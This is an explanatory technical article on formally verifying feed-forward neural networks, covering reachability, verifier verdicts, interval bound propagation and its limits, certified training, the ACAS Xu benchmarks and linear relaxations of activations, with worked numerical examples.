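# Formal verification of feed-forward neural networks through activation approximation and interval reachability

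## What is being proved when a neural network is verified?

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically how the trained network behaves on every input in some set, rather than testing it on a sample. The set is usually infinite, and may contain all the images that differ from one photograph by a small amount per pixel, or all the encounters in which another aircraft is far away and slow. A verifier is a program that takes the network, the set of inputs and a requirement on the outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the set meets the requirement. The work belongs to formal methods, a branch of computer science that developed around ordinary programs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that a network follows a precise sequence of instructions and is therefore open to proof, even though it is not a program in the ordinary sense, since a machine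 trains it.

### Layers, activations and scores

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer, without loops. Each layer maps a list of numbers z to σ(Wz + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of biases, and σ is an activation function applied to each entry. Each entry of the result is called a neuron, and the network is a function f that applies the layers in turn. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay constant during verification.

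The activation function has to be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers would reduce to a single linear formula. The most common choice in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Older networks often use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, or the hyperbolic tangent, a similar curve that rises from −1 to 1.

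In a classifier, the last layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a verifier can omit it when checking only which class is predicted.

### Why testing leaves gaps

The usual way to check a network is to run it on many inputs and look at the outputs, but this can miss large errors, as a small example from Bollig shows. A network with three ReLU neurons can compute the larger of two numbers exactly, as ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). Another network of the same shape, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). From these tests, it also appears to compute the maximum, with a small error. But for (−5, −5) all three ReLU neurons output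 0, so the network returns only its last bias, 0.07, when the right answer is −5.

Testing more inputs shrinks the gaps between tested points but does not close them. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) notes that the input space is effectively infinite, so nobody can check every point. The same problem came up for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose developers had tested earlier designs in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that such tests cannot show that a network is free of faults, because a network is continuous and a fault can lie between the tested points.

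A directed search finds errors more effectively than random sampling, but it can still miss them. An adversarial attack starts from a correctly classified input and follows the slope of the scores towards a wrong answer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using an image of a handwritten eight. A standard attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts finds no change that stops the network from classifying the image as an eight. An exhaustive search within the same limits finds a change that makes the network classify it as a two, so the network is not robust at that image even though the attack failed.

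### Regions and requirements

Verifying a neural network means proving an exact statement about it, called a property. "The network is correct" is too vague to prove. Proving that a classifier recognises dogs, for example, would require a mathematical definition of which images show a dog, and as Bollig remarks, anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. Verifiers therefore prove narrower properties, which all have the form used by Liu and colleagues: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. X is the input region, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and Y is the set of permitted outputs.

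When the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can specify a meaningful region directly. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) give an example from the ACAS Xu networks. If the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. This property covers every combination of values within the limits, not just a sample of encounters.

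No list of limits on pixel values defines the images that contain a pedestrian, so for images, sound and similar data the usual property is local robustness, which means that every input within a small distance ε of a given input x0 gets the same class. If the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, these inputs form a box that runs from x0 − ε to x0 + ε in each coordinate. Definitions differ on which class the network must give. Lemesle and colleagues use the network's own answer at x0, so a network that classifies a cat as a dog throughout the box satisfies the property. Gowal and colleagues use the true label, so the same network violates it.

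The reachable set consists of all outputs that the network f produces from the input region. The property holds exactly when this set lies inside Y, the set of allowed outputs. The property can also be stated in terms of forbidden outputs. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, call a set of outputs O reachable from a set of inputs I if some x in I has f(x) in O. A safety proof then shows that the forbidden outputs are unreachable.

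### From a forbidden class to a difference of scores

For a classifier, the forbidden output is often a class, called the target class because an attacker might aim for it. Let yₜ be its score and yⱼ the score of any other class j. The target class is reachable if a single input in the region gives yₜ ≥ yⱼ for every j. A tie counts as reachable, which is the cautious choice because the winner of a tie depends on the implementation.

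The target class t is unreachable if a single other class scores higher than it throughout the region. In a robustness problem, the natural class to compare it with is the correct class c. If the minimum of the margin y_c − yₜ over the region is positive, the network cannot predict t anywhere in the region. A full robustness proof repeats this check for every wrong class, so a network with ten classes requires nine checks.

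Finding one rival class that outscores the target throughout a region is sufficient to prove that the target never wins there, but it is not always necessary. Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, the target class always scores 0, and two rivals score x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1. The better rival always scores at least 0.1, so the target never wins. But each rival falls to −0.9 at one end of the region, so neither beats the target everywhere. Splitting the region at x = 0 solves this, because a single rival outscores the target throughout each half.

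A verifier should bound the margin itself rather than the two scores separately, because separate bounds can allow combinations of scores that no input produces. For example, suppose the correct class scores s + 1 and the target class scores s, where s depends on the input and ranges from 0 to 5. The correct class's score then lies between 1 and 6, and the target class's score between 0 and 5. From these intervals alone, the margin could be as low as 1 − 5 = −4. But the margin is always 1, because both scores contain the same s.

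The remedy requires almost no extra computation. The last layer of a classifier is normally linear, so each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons plus a bias. Gowal and colleagues merge this layer with the property by subtracting the target class's weights and bias from those of the correct class, then bounding the single weighted sum that results. In the example, s has weight 1 in both scores, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves only the constant 1. Dependencies that arise in earlier layers are harder to cancel, and much of the effort in verification goes into tracking them.

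### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two classes, A and B:

```
z1 = x1 + x2          h1 = ReLU(z1)
z2 = x1 - x2          h2 = ReLU(z2)

score of A = 2.6      score of B = h1 + h2
```

The network should always output A, and B is the target class. The margin is 2.6 − (h1 + h2), so verification depends on how large h1 + h2 can become.

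Each ReLU returns the larger of 0 and its argument, so h1 + h2 is the largest of 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. In terms of the inputs, these are 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, and none of them exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum equals 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1. For example, the input (1, 0) gives h1 = h2 = 1, and the input (1, 1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. The true maximum of h1 + h2 is therefore 2, so the smallest margin is 0.6 and B is unreachable.

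The reachable set here also has a simple shape. The possible pairs (h1, h2) fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), so each neuron can reach 2, but they can't both reach it at the same input.

### Proved, violated, unknown

Larger networks cannot be analyzed with a few lines of algebra, and computing the reachable set exactly is NP-complete even when every activation is a ReLU. Most verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the whole reachable set and may also contain other points. If the over-approximation contains no forbidden output, neither does the reachable set. In the small network, the true maximum of h1 + h2 is 2, but an upper bound of 2.5 is enough to prove that B is unreachable, with a guaranteed margin of 0.1.

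An upper limit of 3 on B's score does not settle whether the property holds. Some input may bring the score above 2.6, or the over-approximation may have added all the points above 2.6. A verifier may also propose a specific input as a counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes such reports as possible false alarms, because the proposed input may be spurious, meaning that the network's actual output for it is acceptable. A real counterexample is an input in the region whose actual output violates the property.

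This leaves three possible verdicts. "Proved" means that the property holds on the entire region. "Violated" means that the verifier has found a counterexample. "Unknown" means that it has established neither, often because its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network once on the reported input, but a claim of proof covers infinitely many inputs and can't be checked so simply. When tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, the tool that reports a violation must therefore produce a valid counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A correct "proved" or "violated" verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

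*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verification methods from a safety perspective. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "violated". Neither property is much use alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. Even a verifier with both properties can be useless in practice if it takes years to return an answer.

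Definitions of "sound" and "complete" vary across the literature. Liu and colleagues use "sound" as above, but for completeness they also require every reported violation to be real. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, call an algorithm sound if its answer is correct whether it reports that the property holds or that it is violated, and complete if it always terminates. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) applies the terms to computed sets, calling a set sound if it contains every real output and complete if it contains nothing else.

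### Verification and reachability are the same problem

Isac and colleagues proved that bounding one margin is as general a problem as verification. Verification means deciding whether some input produces outputs that satisfy a given combination of linear inequalities, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Reachability means deciding whether a network with a single output can make that output 0 or more, so it is a special case of verification. Conversely, for any network and any such combination of inequalities, there is a slightly larger network with one output whose reachability question always has the same answer as the original verification question.

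The proof builds the larger network by adding neurons after the original outputs:

- For a single inequality, such as "B scores at least as much as A", one linear neuron computes a = (score of B) − (score of A). It is 0 or more exactly when the inequality holds.
- For "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0", the construction computes −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b). If both conditions hold, both terms vanish and the result is 0. If a = 3 and b = −0.5, the result is −0.5, and the large surplus in a cannot hide the failure of b.
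- For "not a ≥ 0", which means a < 0, the construction adds an extra input ε, greater than 0 and at most 1, and computes −ε − a. Some permitted ε makes this 0 or more whenever a is far enough below 0, and the proof shows that one small ε can serve all the negations in a formula together.

"Or" needs no separate step, since "and" and "not" can express it. Each step adds a fixed number of neurons, so the new network's size grows only in proportion to the size of the old one plus the length of the formula. Earlier work had used similar constructions for particular cases, but Isac and colleagues knew of no previous formal proof. With this construction, a tool that can only decide whether one number reaches 0 can, in principle, answer every question built from linear inequalities on the outputs. This includes questions that compare two networks, because both can become parts of one larger network.

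### Properties written as counterexamples

Verifiers need the property in a file, and the standard language for such files is VNN-LIB. The convention in VNN-COMP runs opposite to what a newcomer might expect. The file does not state what should be true of the network. It describes a counterexample, and the verifier looks for an input that fits the description. For the two-input network, with X0 and X1 for the inputs, Y0 for the score of A and Y1 for the score of B, the file contains these lines:

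```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= X1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X1 1.0))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

The first four lines give the input region. The last line adds the condition that A scores no more than B. No input in the region meets this condition, so the query is unsatisfiable, which means that the property holds. If the query were satisfiable, a counterexample would exist. For local robustness with ten classes, the file joins nine inequalities with "or", since the property is violated if any wrong class wins.

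Until recently, this language had no formal definition, and different tools accepted slightly different files. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies one. Under its definition, a query is satisfiable if some assignment of inputs makes all the assertions true. The new version also requires each query to specify a number type. The type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, although computers run it with rounded numbers.

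### From twenty neurons to collision avoidance

The first proofs concerned very small networks. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a survey, traces the field to a "seminal contribution" by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. Their 2010 paper, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the network with a coarser model made of linear constraints, built so that any proof about the model also holds for the network. When the model produced a spurious counterexample, they refined the model and tried again. The approach scaled poorly, and according to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools before 2017 could handle only small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

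In 2017, Lomuscio and Maganti checked a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, a network with four inputs and three hidden layers of 16 neurons. One property requires the network to strongly favour pushing the cart right whenever the pole leans right by 4 to 5 degrees and the cart is near the centre and moving slowly. Their solver found no violation anywhere in that region.

The ACAS Xu networks became the best-known test case. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes ACAS Xu as the version for unmanned aircraft of ACAS X, a family that also includes a replacement for the collision-avoidance equipment airliners carry now. ACAS Xu decides by looking up the current encounter in a table that needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified avionics. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU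 neurons in six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The lowest score wins, so the inequalities between classes are the reverse of those for networks in which the highest score wins.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties with their verifier, Reluplex. Some of the results were:

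| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | Holds for 41 networks, timeout for 4 |
| 2 | Similar encounters: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Holds for 1 network, fails for 35 |
| 3 and 4 | Intruder directly ahead: the answer is never "clear of conflict" | Both hold for all 42 networks tested |
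| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | Fails |

Properties 3 and 4 are claims that a class is unreachable, like the claim about B in the small network. In the failure on property 2, the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the requirement had not allowed for the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. In the failure on property 8, the counterexample revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Time was also a constraint, as the 41 successful proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours of computing.

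ACAS Xu was still among the competition's benchmarks in 2026, but the operational system relies on certified tables instead of the networks, according to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. They compared five of the 45 networks with those tables. The networks agreed in 92 to 99% of cases where the table entry is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of cases where it is a manoeuvre. The ten properties don't rule this out, because each covers only a chosen region and none requires a network to match the table everywhere.

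The properties also concern a single piece of advice, while an encounter in the air involves many, each of which changes the situation for the next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the networks and the moving aircraft together. The analysis was intended to prove the combination safe, but it found many scenarios that end in a near mid-air collision, even assuming ideal sensors and manoeuvring.

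## How much can plain interval arithmetic prove?

The simplest over-approximation of a reachable set is a box, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit but ignores how neurons relate to each other. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes these limits layer by layer, using arithmetic on ranges instead of single numbers. It takes very little computation, but it usually can't prove much about networks that weren't trained for it.

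### Pushing a box through a layer

A neuron with limits l and u has the centre μ = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2. For a layer that computes Wz + b, Gowal and colleagues use this rule:

```
new centre = W·μ + b
new radius = |W|·r
```

Here |W| is the matrix W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A weighted sum is furthest from its centre when every input is at the end of its range that moves the sum in the same direction. Each input then contributes its radius times the absolute value of its weight. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) write the same rule with limits instead of centres in *Verified SHAP*. To get the upper limit of the sum, they multiply each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit. They do the reverse for the lower limit.

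Activation functions are easier to bound. ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent never decrease, so applying one of them to the lower and upper ends of an interval gives its smallest and largest values there. ReLU turns [−2, 2] into [0, 2], and the sigmoid turns [0.3, 1.5] into roughly [0.57, 0.82].

The method is sound because each step returns an interval that contains every value the step can produce from the incoming intervals. The true input lies in the input box, so the true values after the first layer lie in the next box, and so on to the output. Each layer takes two matrix products, one for the centre and one for the radius, which is about as much computation as running the network on two inputs.

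For the two-input network from the previous section, the calculation takes a few lines:

```
x1, x2     centre 0, radius 1
z1, z2     centre 0, radius 2      each in [-2, 2]
h1, h2                             each in [0, 2]
h1 + h2                            in [0, 4]
margin     2.6 - (h1 + h2)         in [-1.4, 2.6]
```

Since the true minimum of the margin is 0.6, the interval bound of −1.4 is correct but useless, and the verdict is "unknown".

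### Where the precision goes

The intervals for z1 and z2 are exact. The input (1, 1) gives z1 = 2, and (1, −1) gives z2 = 2. The error comes from the last step, which adds the upper limits of h1 and h2 as if the two neurons could vary independently. They can't both equal 2, because x2 would have to be both 1 and −1. The smallest box around the triangle of possible pairs (h1, h2) includes the impossible corner (2, 2), which produces the 4. This long-standing weakness of interval arithmetic is known as the dependency problem.

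In a network without activations, both the true range and the interval bound have simple formulas, which Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, use to measure the loss. If every input has radius ε and the layers have weight matrices W1 to WL, then:

```
true radius     = |WL · ... · W1| · ε
interval radius = |WL| · ... · |W1| · ε
```

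The true radius comes from multiplying the weight matrices first and then taking absolute values. Interval arithmetic takes absolute values at every layer, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. Without its ReLUs, the small network would compute (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which has radius 2. Interval arithmetic adds the two contributions of x2 instead of cancelling them and gets radius 4.

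The excess compounds with depth. For example, if each layer turns a pair (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), two layers return (2a, 2b) and ten return (32a, 32b), so inputs between −1 and 1 give outputs between −32 and 32. Interval arithmetic doubles the interval's radius at each layer, so its output bounds after ten layers are −1,024 and 1,024.

Mao and colleagues define "tightness" as the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius, so a tightness of 1 means that the interval bounds are exact. They calculated it for networks without activations and with random weights, as before training. With two layers and d neurons between them, tightness falls in proportion to 1/√d. At d = 500 it is about 0.056, so the intervals are 18 times too wide. Every two further layers of that width multiply the overestimate by at least the same factor, so with six layers the intervals are at least 5,700 times too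 wide. Smaller initial weights do not help, because they shrink both radii equally. In experiments with ReLU networks, tightness also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

Plain interval arithmetic also overestimates the output range of networks trained in the ordinary way. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) compares it with a method that expresses each neuron as a formula in the inputs. On a trained network described as three layers of 50 neurons, with input intervals 0.02 wide, the outputs had an average width of 4.70 with plain intervals and 0.62 with formulas. On one with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the widths were 1,088.51 and 1.20. The formulas also overestimate the range somewhat, so the true excess from plain intervals is larger than these differences. Plain intervals were faster, taking 0.9 milliseconds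 on a graphics processor for the larger network, compared with 4.6 for the formulas.

Plain interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for some networks. Mao and colleagues proved that two layers without activations have exact interval bounds if and only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them contribute with the same sign. The small network breaks this condition because x2 reaches the sum through h1 with a plus and through h2 with a minus. Non-negative weights always satisfy it, but they restrict a network severely. Mixed signs also leave little freedom. If the two layers multiply out to a d-by-d matrix and no weight is zero, the designer can choose only 2d − 1 of the matrix's d² signs, or 199 of 10,000 when d = 100.

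### Training the network to suit the bounds

Verification normally takes the network as given, but a network can also be trained so that its interval bounds are tight enough to verify it. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues showed that this works far better than the looseness of interval bounds would suggest.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is small when the correct class scores well above the others. Gowal and colleagues added a second term, computed from the worst scores that the intervals allow. It uses the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class:

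```
loss = κ · (loss at the original input)
     + (1 - κ) · (loss at the worst-case interval scores)
```

In the small network, the scores at the input (0, 0) are 2.6 for A and 0 for B, which give a cross-entropy of 0.07. The worst-case interval scores are 2.6 for A and 4 for B, which give 1.62. Ordinary training would therefore change the weights little here, while adding the second term would change them much more.

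For example, the first layer could be replaced by z1 = x1 + a·x2 and z2 = x1 − a·x2, with training reducing a from 1. The interval bound on h1 + h2 is then 2·(1 + a). At a = 0.2 it is 2.4, so the margin is at least 0.2 and interval arithmetic alone proves that A always wins. The true maximum of h1 + h2 is 2 for every a between 0 and 1, so training has not improved the worst case. It has only reduced a dependency that intervals cannot track. It has also made the network less responsive to x2, which matters if x2 carries information that the classifier needs.

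The second term disrupts training if it acts at full strength from the start. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with κ = 1 and an input region of size zero, then gradually lowered κ to 1/2 and enlarged the region. They found in tests that the gradual enlargement was necessary. For a small digit classifier, each pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for standard training, 8.5 seconds for training on adversarial examples, and two minutes for an earlier method for training provable networks.

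The table shows results on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 8/255 is eight of the 255 brightness steps. Verified error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which the verifier fails to prove robustness.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary error, standard training | Ordinary error, interval training | Verified error, intervals only | Verified error, exact solver |
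|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65% | 1.66% | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.66% | 29.84% | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66% | 50.51% | 68.44% | 67.96% |

After interval training, a solver that needs far more computation proves almost nothing beyond what interval arithmetic proves on MNIST, or on CIFAR-10 at the larger distance. But interval training raises the error on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs from one in six to one in two. On a reduced version of the 1,000-class ImageNet, it raises ordinary error from 48.84% to 84.04%, and the verified error is 93.87% for changes of a single brightness step. Random guessing would have an error of 99.9%, so the proofs do contain some information, though the classifier is poor.

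### How much tightness a network needs

Mao and colleagues give a reason for the loss of accuracy. Interval training pushes the network towards the sign condition, under which positive and negative contributions cannot cancel, and this restricts the functions it can learn. They compared several training methods on the same four-layer network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, measuring tightness for very small changes around each image:

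| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| Full interval training | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's classification is correct and provably robust. IBP-R uses interval bounds only as a mild penalty. SABR propagates a small box through the network instead of the whole input region, and places that box where an attack does the most damage. Neither method's training loss bounds the true worst case, but the certified figures are still valid because they come from running a sound verifier after training.

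Full interval training at this distance sacrifices accuracy for tightness that is unnecessary when a stronger verifier is available afterwards. At ε = 8/255, however, full interval training certifies 31.0% of images, nearly as many as SABR (31.2%, with a tightness of 0.950) and more than IBP-R (27.9%).

When Mao and colleagues varied network depth from 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that could be certified with intervals peaked at 7 layers. Widening the network kept raising the share, with diminishing returns. This fits the calculation for random weights, where adding depth loosens the bounds much more than adding width.

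### Why looser bounds can train better

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) reports that no tighter bounding method consistently beat intervals in training across four datasets, although tighter bounds might be expected to work better. The researchers trained the same MNIST network with several bounding methods and certified it with the same method each time. Intervals certified 86.8% of images at ε = 0.3, while CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines and is much tighter on ordinary networks, certified 70.2%.

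A method whose bounds are always at least as tight as another's can certify every network that the looser method can, so its best possible result is at least as good. hBox, one of the methods compared, is provably tighter than intervals, but it certified only 83.7% on that network, and 57.0% on another where intervals certified 74.0%. Training must therefore be failing to find good weights. It follows the slope of the loss downhill, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two features of tighter bounds that interfere with this.

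Some bounds jump when a trainable parameter changes slightly. Take a neuron ReLU(x + w) + 1, with input x between −1 and 1 and a trainable parameter w between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is always 1. For w ≤ 0, CROWN bounds the ReLU below by the constant 0 and gets exactly 1. For w > 0, it uses the line x + w instead and the bound becomes w, so the bound drops from 1 to 0 as w crosses 0. The slope of the loss just before such a jump does not reflect the jump, so a small training step can move the parameters into a much worse region, where they can remain stuck.

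Other bounds change smoothly but in a very complicated way. If training shifts the first layer's weights in a fixed direction, interval bounds change piecewise linearly, while CROWN's bounds change as ratios of polynomials. The degree of these polynomials can grow by a factor of three times the layer width with each hidden layer. With four hidden layers of 100 neurons each, it can reach about 5 billion in the worst case. Real networks may stay far below this limit, but such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

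The evidence for jumps is stronger than the evidence for complicated bounds, because Jovanović and colleagues tested jumps separately. They widened every interval before each ReLU, either by a constant 1 or by an amount between 0 and 1 that jumps as the interval's limits change. The constant widening gives strictly looser bounds than the variable one, yet it certified 80.0% of images on average. The variable widening certified 81.8% when the jumps were at whole numbers, but only 57.0% when they were at every thousandth, so a few jumps did no harm but very many did. The evidence for complicated bounds comes mainly from comparisons between existing methods, which differ in several ways at once. When Jovanović and colleagues modified those methods to remove one problem, another often got worse, and none of the modified versions beat intervals. The paradox also has exceptions, since training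 that combines intervals with CROWN often does better than training with intervals alone.

### A suitable network always exists

The interval universal approximation theorem shows that networks with good interval bounds can, in principle, classify well, despite the accuracy lost in training. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved it for ReLU networks in 2020, and Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended it to most activation functions in use.

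Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any tolerance above 0. The theorem states that some network N has interval bounds within δ of the true range of f on every box B in that set:

```
|lower interval bound of N on B - minimum of f on B| ≤ δ
|upper interval bound of N on B - maximum of f on B| ≤ δ
```

If B is a single point, this result reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The general result also implies that if a robust classifier exists for a task, some network makes the same classifications and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic.

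The proof by Wang and colleagues builds the network explicitly. Multiplying a sigmoid's input by a large number turns the sigmoid into a steep step from almost 0 to almost 1. In ReLU networks, ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) can serve as the step. The difference of two steps is close to 1 on one interval and close to 0 outside a slightly larger one. Combining such differences, one for each input, gives a detector for a box. The proof then cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/3. For each slice, it combines the detectors for the boxes on which f lies above the slice. The result is near 1 on those boxes and near 0 where f lies below the slice. Adding the results for all slices and multiplying by δ/3 gives an approximation of f.

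Interval arithmetic still adds the limits of the slices as if the slices were independent, but this loosens the bounds only slightly here, because every slice is lowest where f is lowest and highest where f is highest. In the small network, h1 and h2 reach their extremes at different inputs, so adding their limits gives bounds that are too loose.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a version for the rounded numbers that computers use, in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. For any target function rounded to such numbers, some network has interval bounds that exactly equal the rounded function's minimum and maximum on every box with inputs between −1 and 1. This holds even if the activation function returns its input unchanged, because rounding makes the additions and multiplications slightly nonlinear.

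### What the theorem leaves out

The constructed network is far too large to build for images, because the number of detectors grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a 28-by-28 image, even a grid that splits each pixel's range in half has 2^784 cells, or roughly 10^236.

Wang and colleagues studied the problem of finding the range of a given network, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, to within a tolerance δ. If δ is above 1/2, the problem is trivial, since 1/2 is a good enough estimate for both ends of the range. For any δ below 1/2, they proved it harder than the NP-complete problems, under the standard assumption that the complexity classes NP and coNP differ. An efficient way to convert any network into an equivalent one with tight intervals would solve this problem, because a single interval pass through the converted network would give the range. So no such efficient conversion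 exists under that assumption, even for a network that is already robust.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found cases in which interval arithmetic cannot prove any network correct, whatever its size. In their main example, the network's output should be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. The function 1 − |x|, which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), correctly classifies all inputs within distance c of each point, for any c < 1. Around 0, however, interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent and gives a lower bound of 1 − 2c instead of the true 1 − c. The proof therefore fails once c reaches 1/2.

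Other networks can get closer to 1, but no ReLU network passes the interval test for every c below 1. The network's output has to change sign at −1 and at 1, so it equals 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues proved that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two such points, the interval bounds for some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. For some c below 1, the bounds therefore contain 0 and the proof fails.

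This limit is consistent with the approximation theorem. For any fixed c below 1, a small enough δ yields a network that passes, but each network fails at some c closer to 1. The limit also applies only to a single pass over the whole interval. A verifier that splits the interval at 0 gets exact bounds for 1 − |x| on each half.

The limit is stricter for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, and each point's class must hold within a distance α of it. If there are at least 2/α + 5 points (nine for α = 0.5), no such network passes the interval test. Without the interval test, one hidden layer is enough to classify any number of these points robustly.

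Mirman and colleagues present these results as an explanation for the poor accuracy of provable image classifiers. The results explain at most part of it, because the three-point result holds only when the regions extend until they touch, and the stricter limit applies to networks shallower than those in use. Hwang and colleagues report that ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best provably robust ones reach less than 63%. Their theorem shows that limited expressive power cannot be the cause of this gap.

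In the theorem, the ideal classifier f is given and the weights are chosen to match it, and the proofs for real-valued networks use very large weights. Training starts with only labelled examples and a network of practical size, whose random initial weights can make the interval bounds thousands of times too wide. It must then find accurate weights and tight bounds together by gradient descent. Mao and colleagues cite a 2022 result that interval training reaches a global optimum with high probability, but only for wide enough networks. Most existing networks had no interval training, so proving anything about them usually requires bounds that track the inputs their neurons share.

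## How is a nonlinear activation replaced by something easier to bound?

Interval arithmetic keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and discards how the neuron's output varies with its input. To keep that relationship, a verifier needs a description of each activation that it can combine across neurons and layers. Linear functions suit this best, because adding and scaling them gives another linear function.

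Papers use "approximation" for two ways of simplifying an activation. A relaxation bounds the activation above and below with simpler functions, so any property proved using those bounds also holds for the original network. A substitution replaces the activation with another function, which produces a different network. A proof about that network applies to the original only if it also accounts for a bound on the error introduced by the replacement.

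### Enclosure and substitution

For a neuron whose weighted sum z lies between l and u, a linear relaxation replaces the activation with two lines, one below its graph and one above it. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) calls these bounds sound if they hold for every z from l to u. Because the relaxation is an over-approximation, a failed proof leaves the verdict "unknown".

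A common substitution smooths out the corner of ReLU:

```
s(z) = ln(1 + exp(k·z)) / k
s(z) - ReLU(z) = ln(1 + exp(-k·|z|)) / k
```

The error is largest at z = 0, where it equals ln 2/k. For k = 10 this is 0.069, so in the two-input network the sum h1 + h2 changes by at most 0.139. The smoothed network's largest value of h1 + h2 is 2.069, which leaves a margin of at least 0.531. Subtracting the possible error gives 0.392, a valid lower bound on the original network's margin. The true minimum margin is 0.6.

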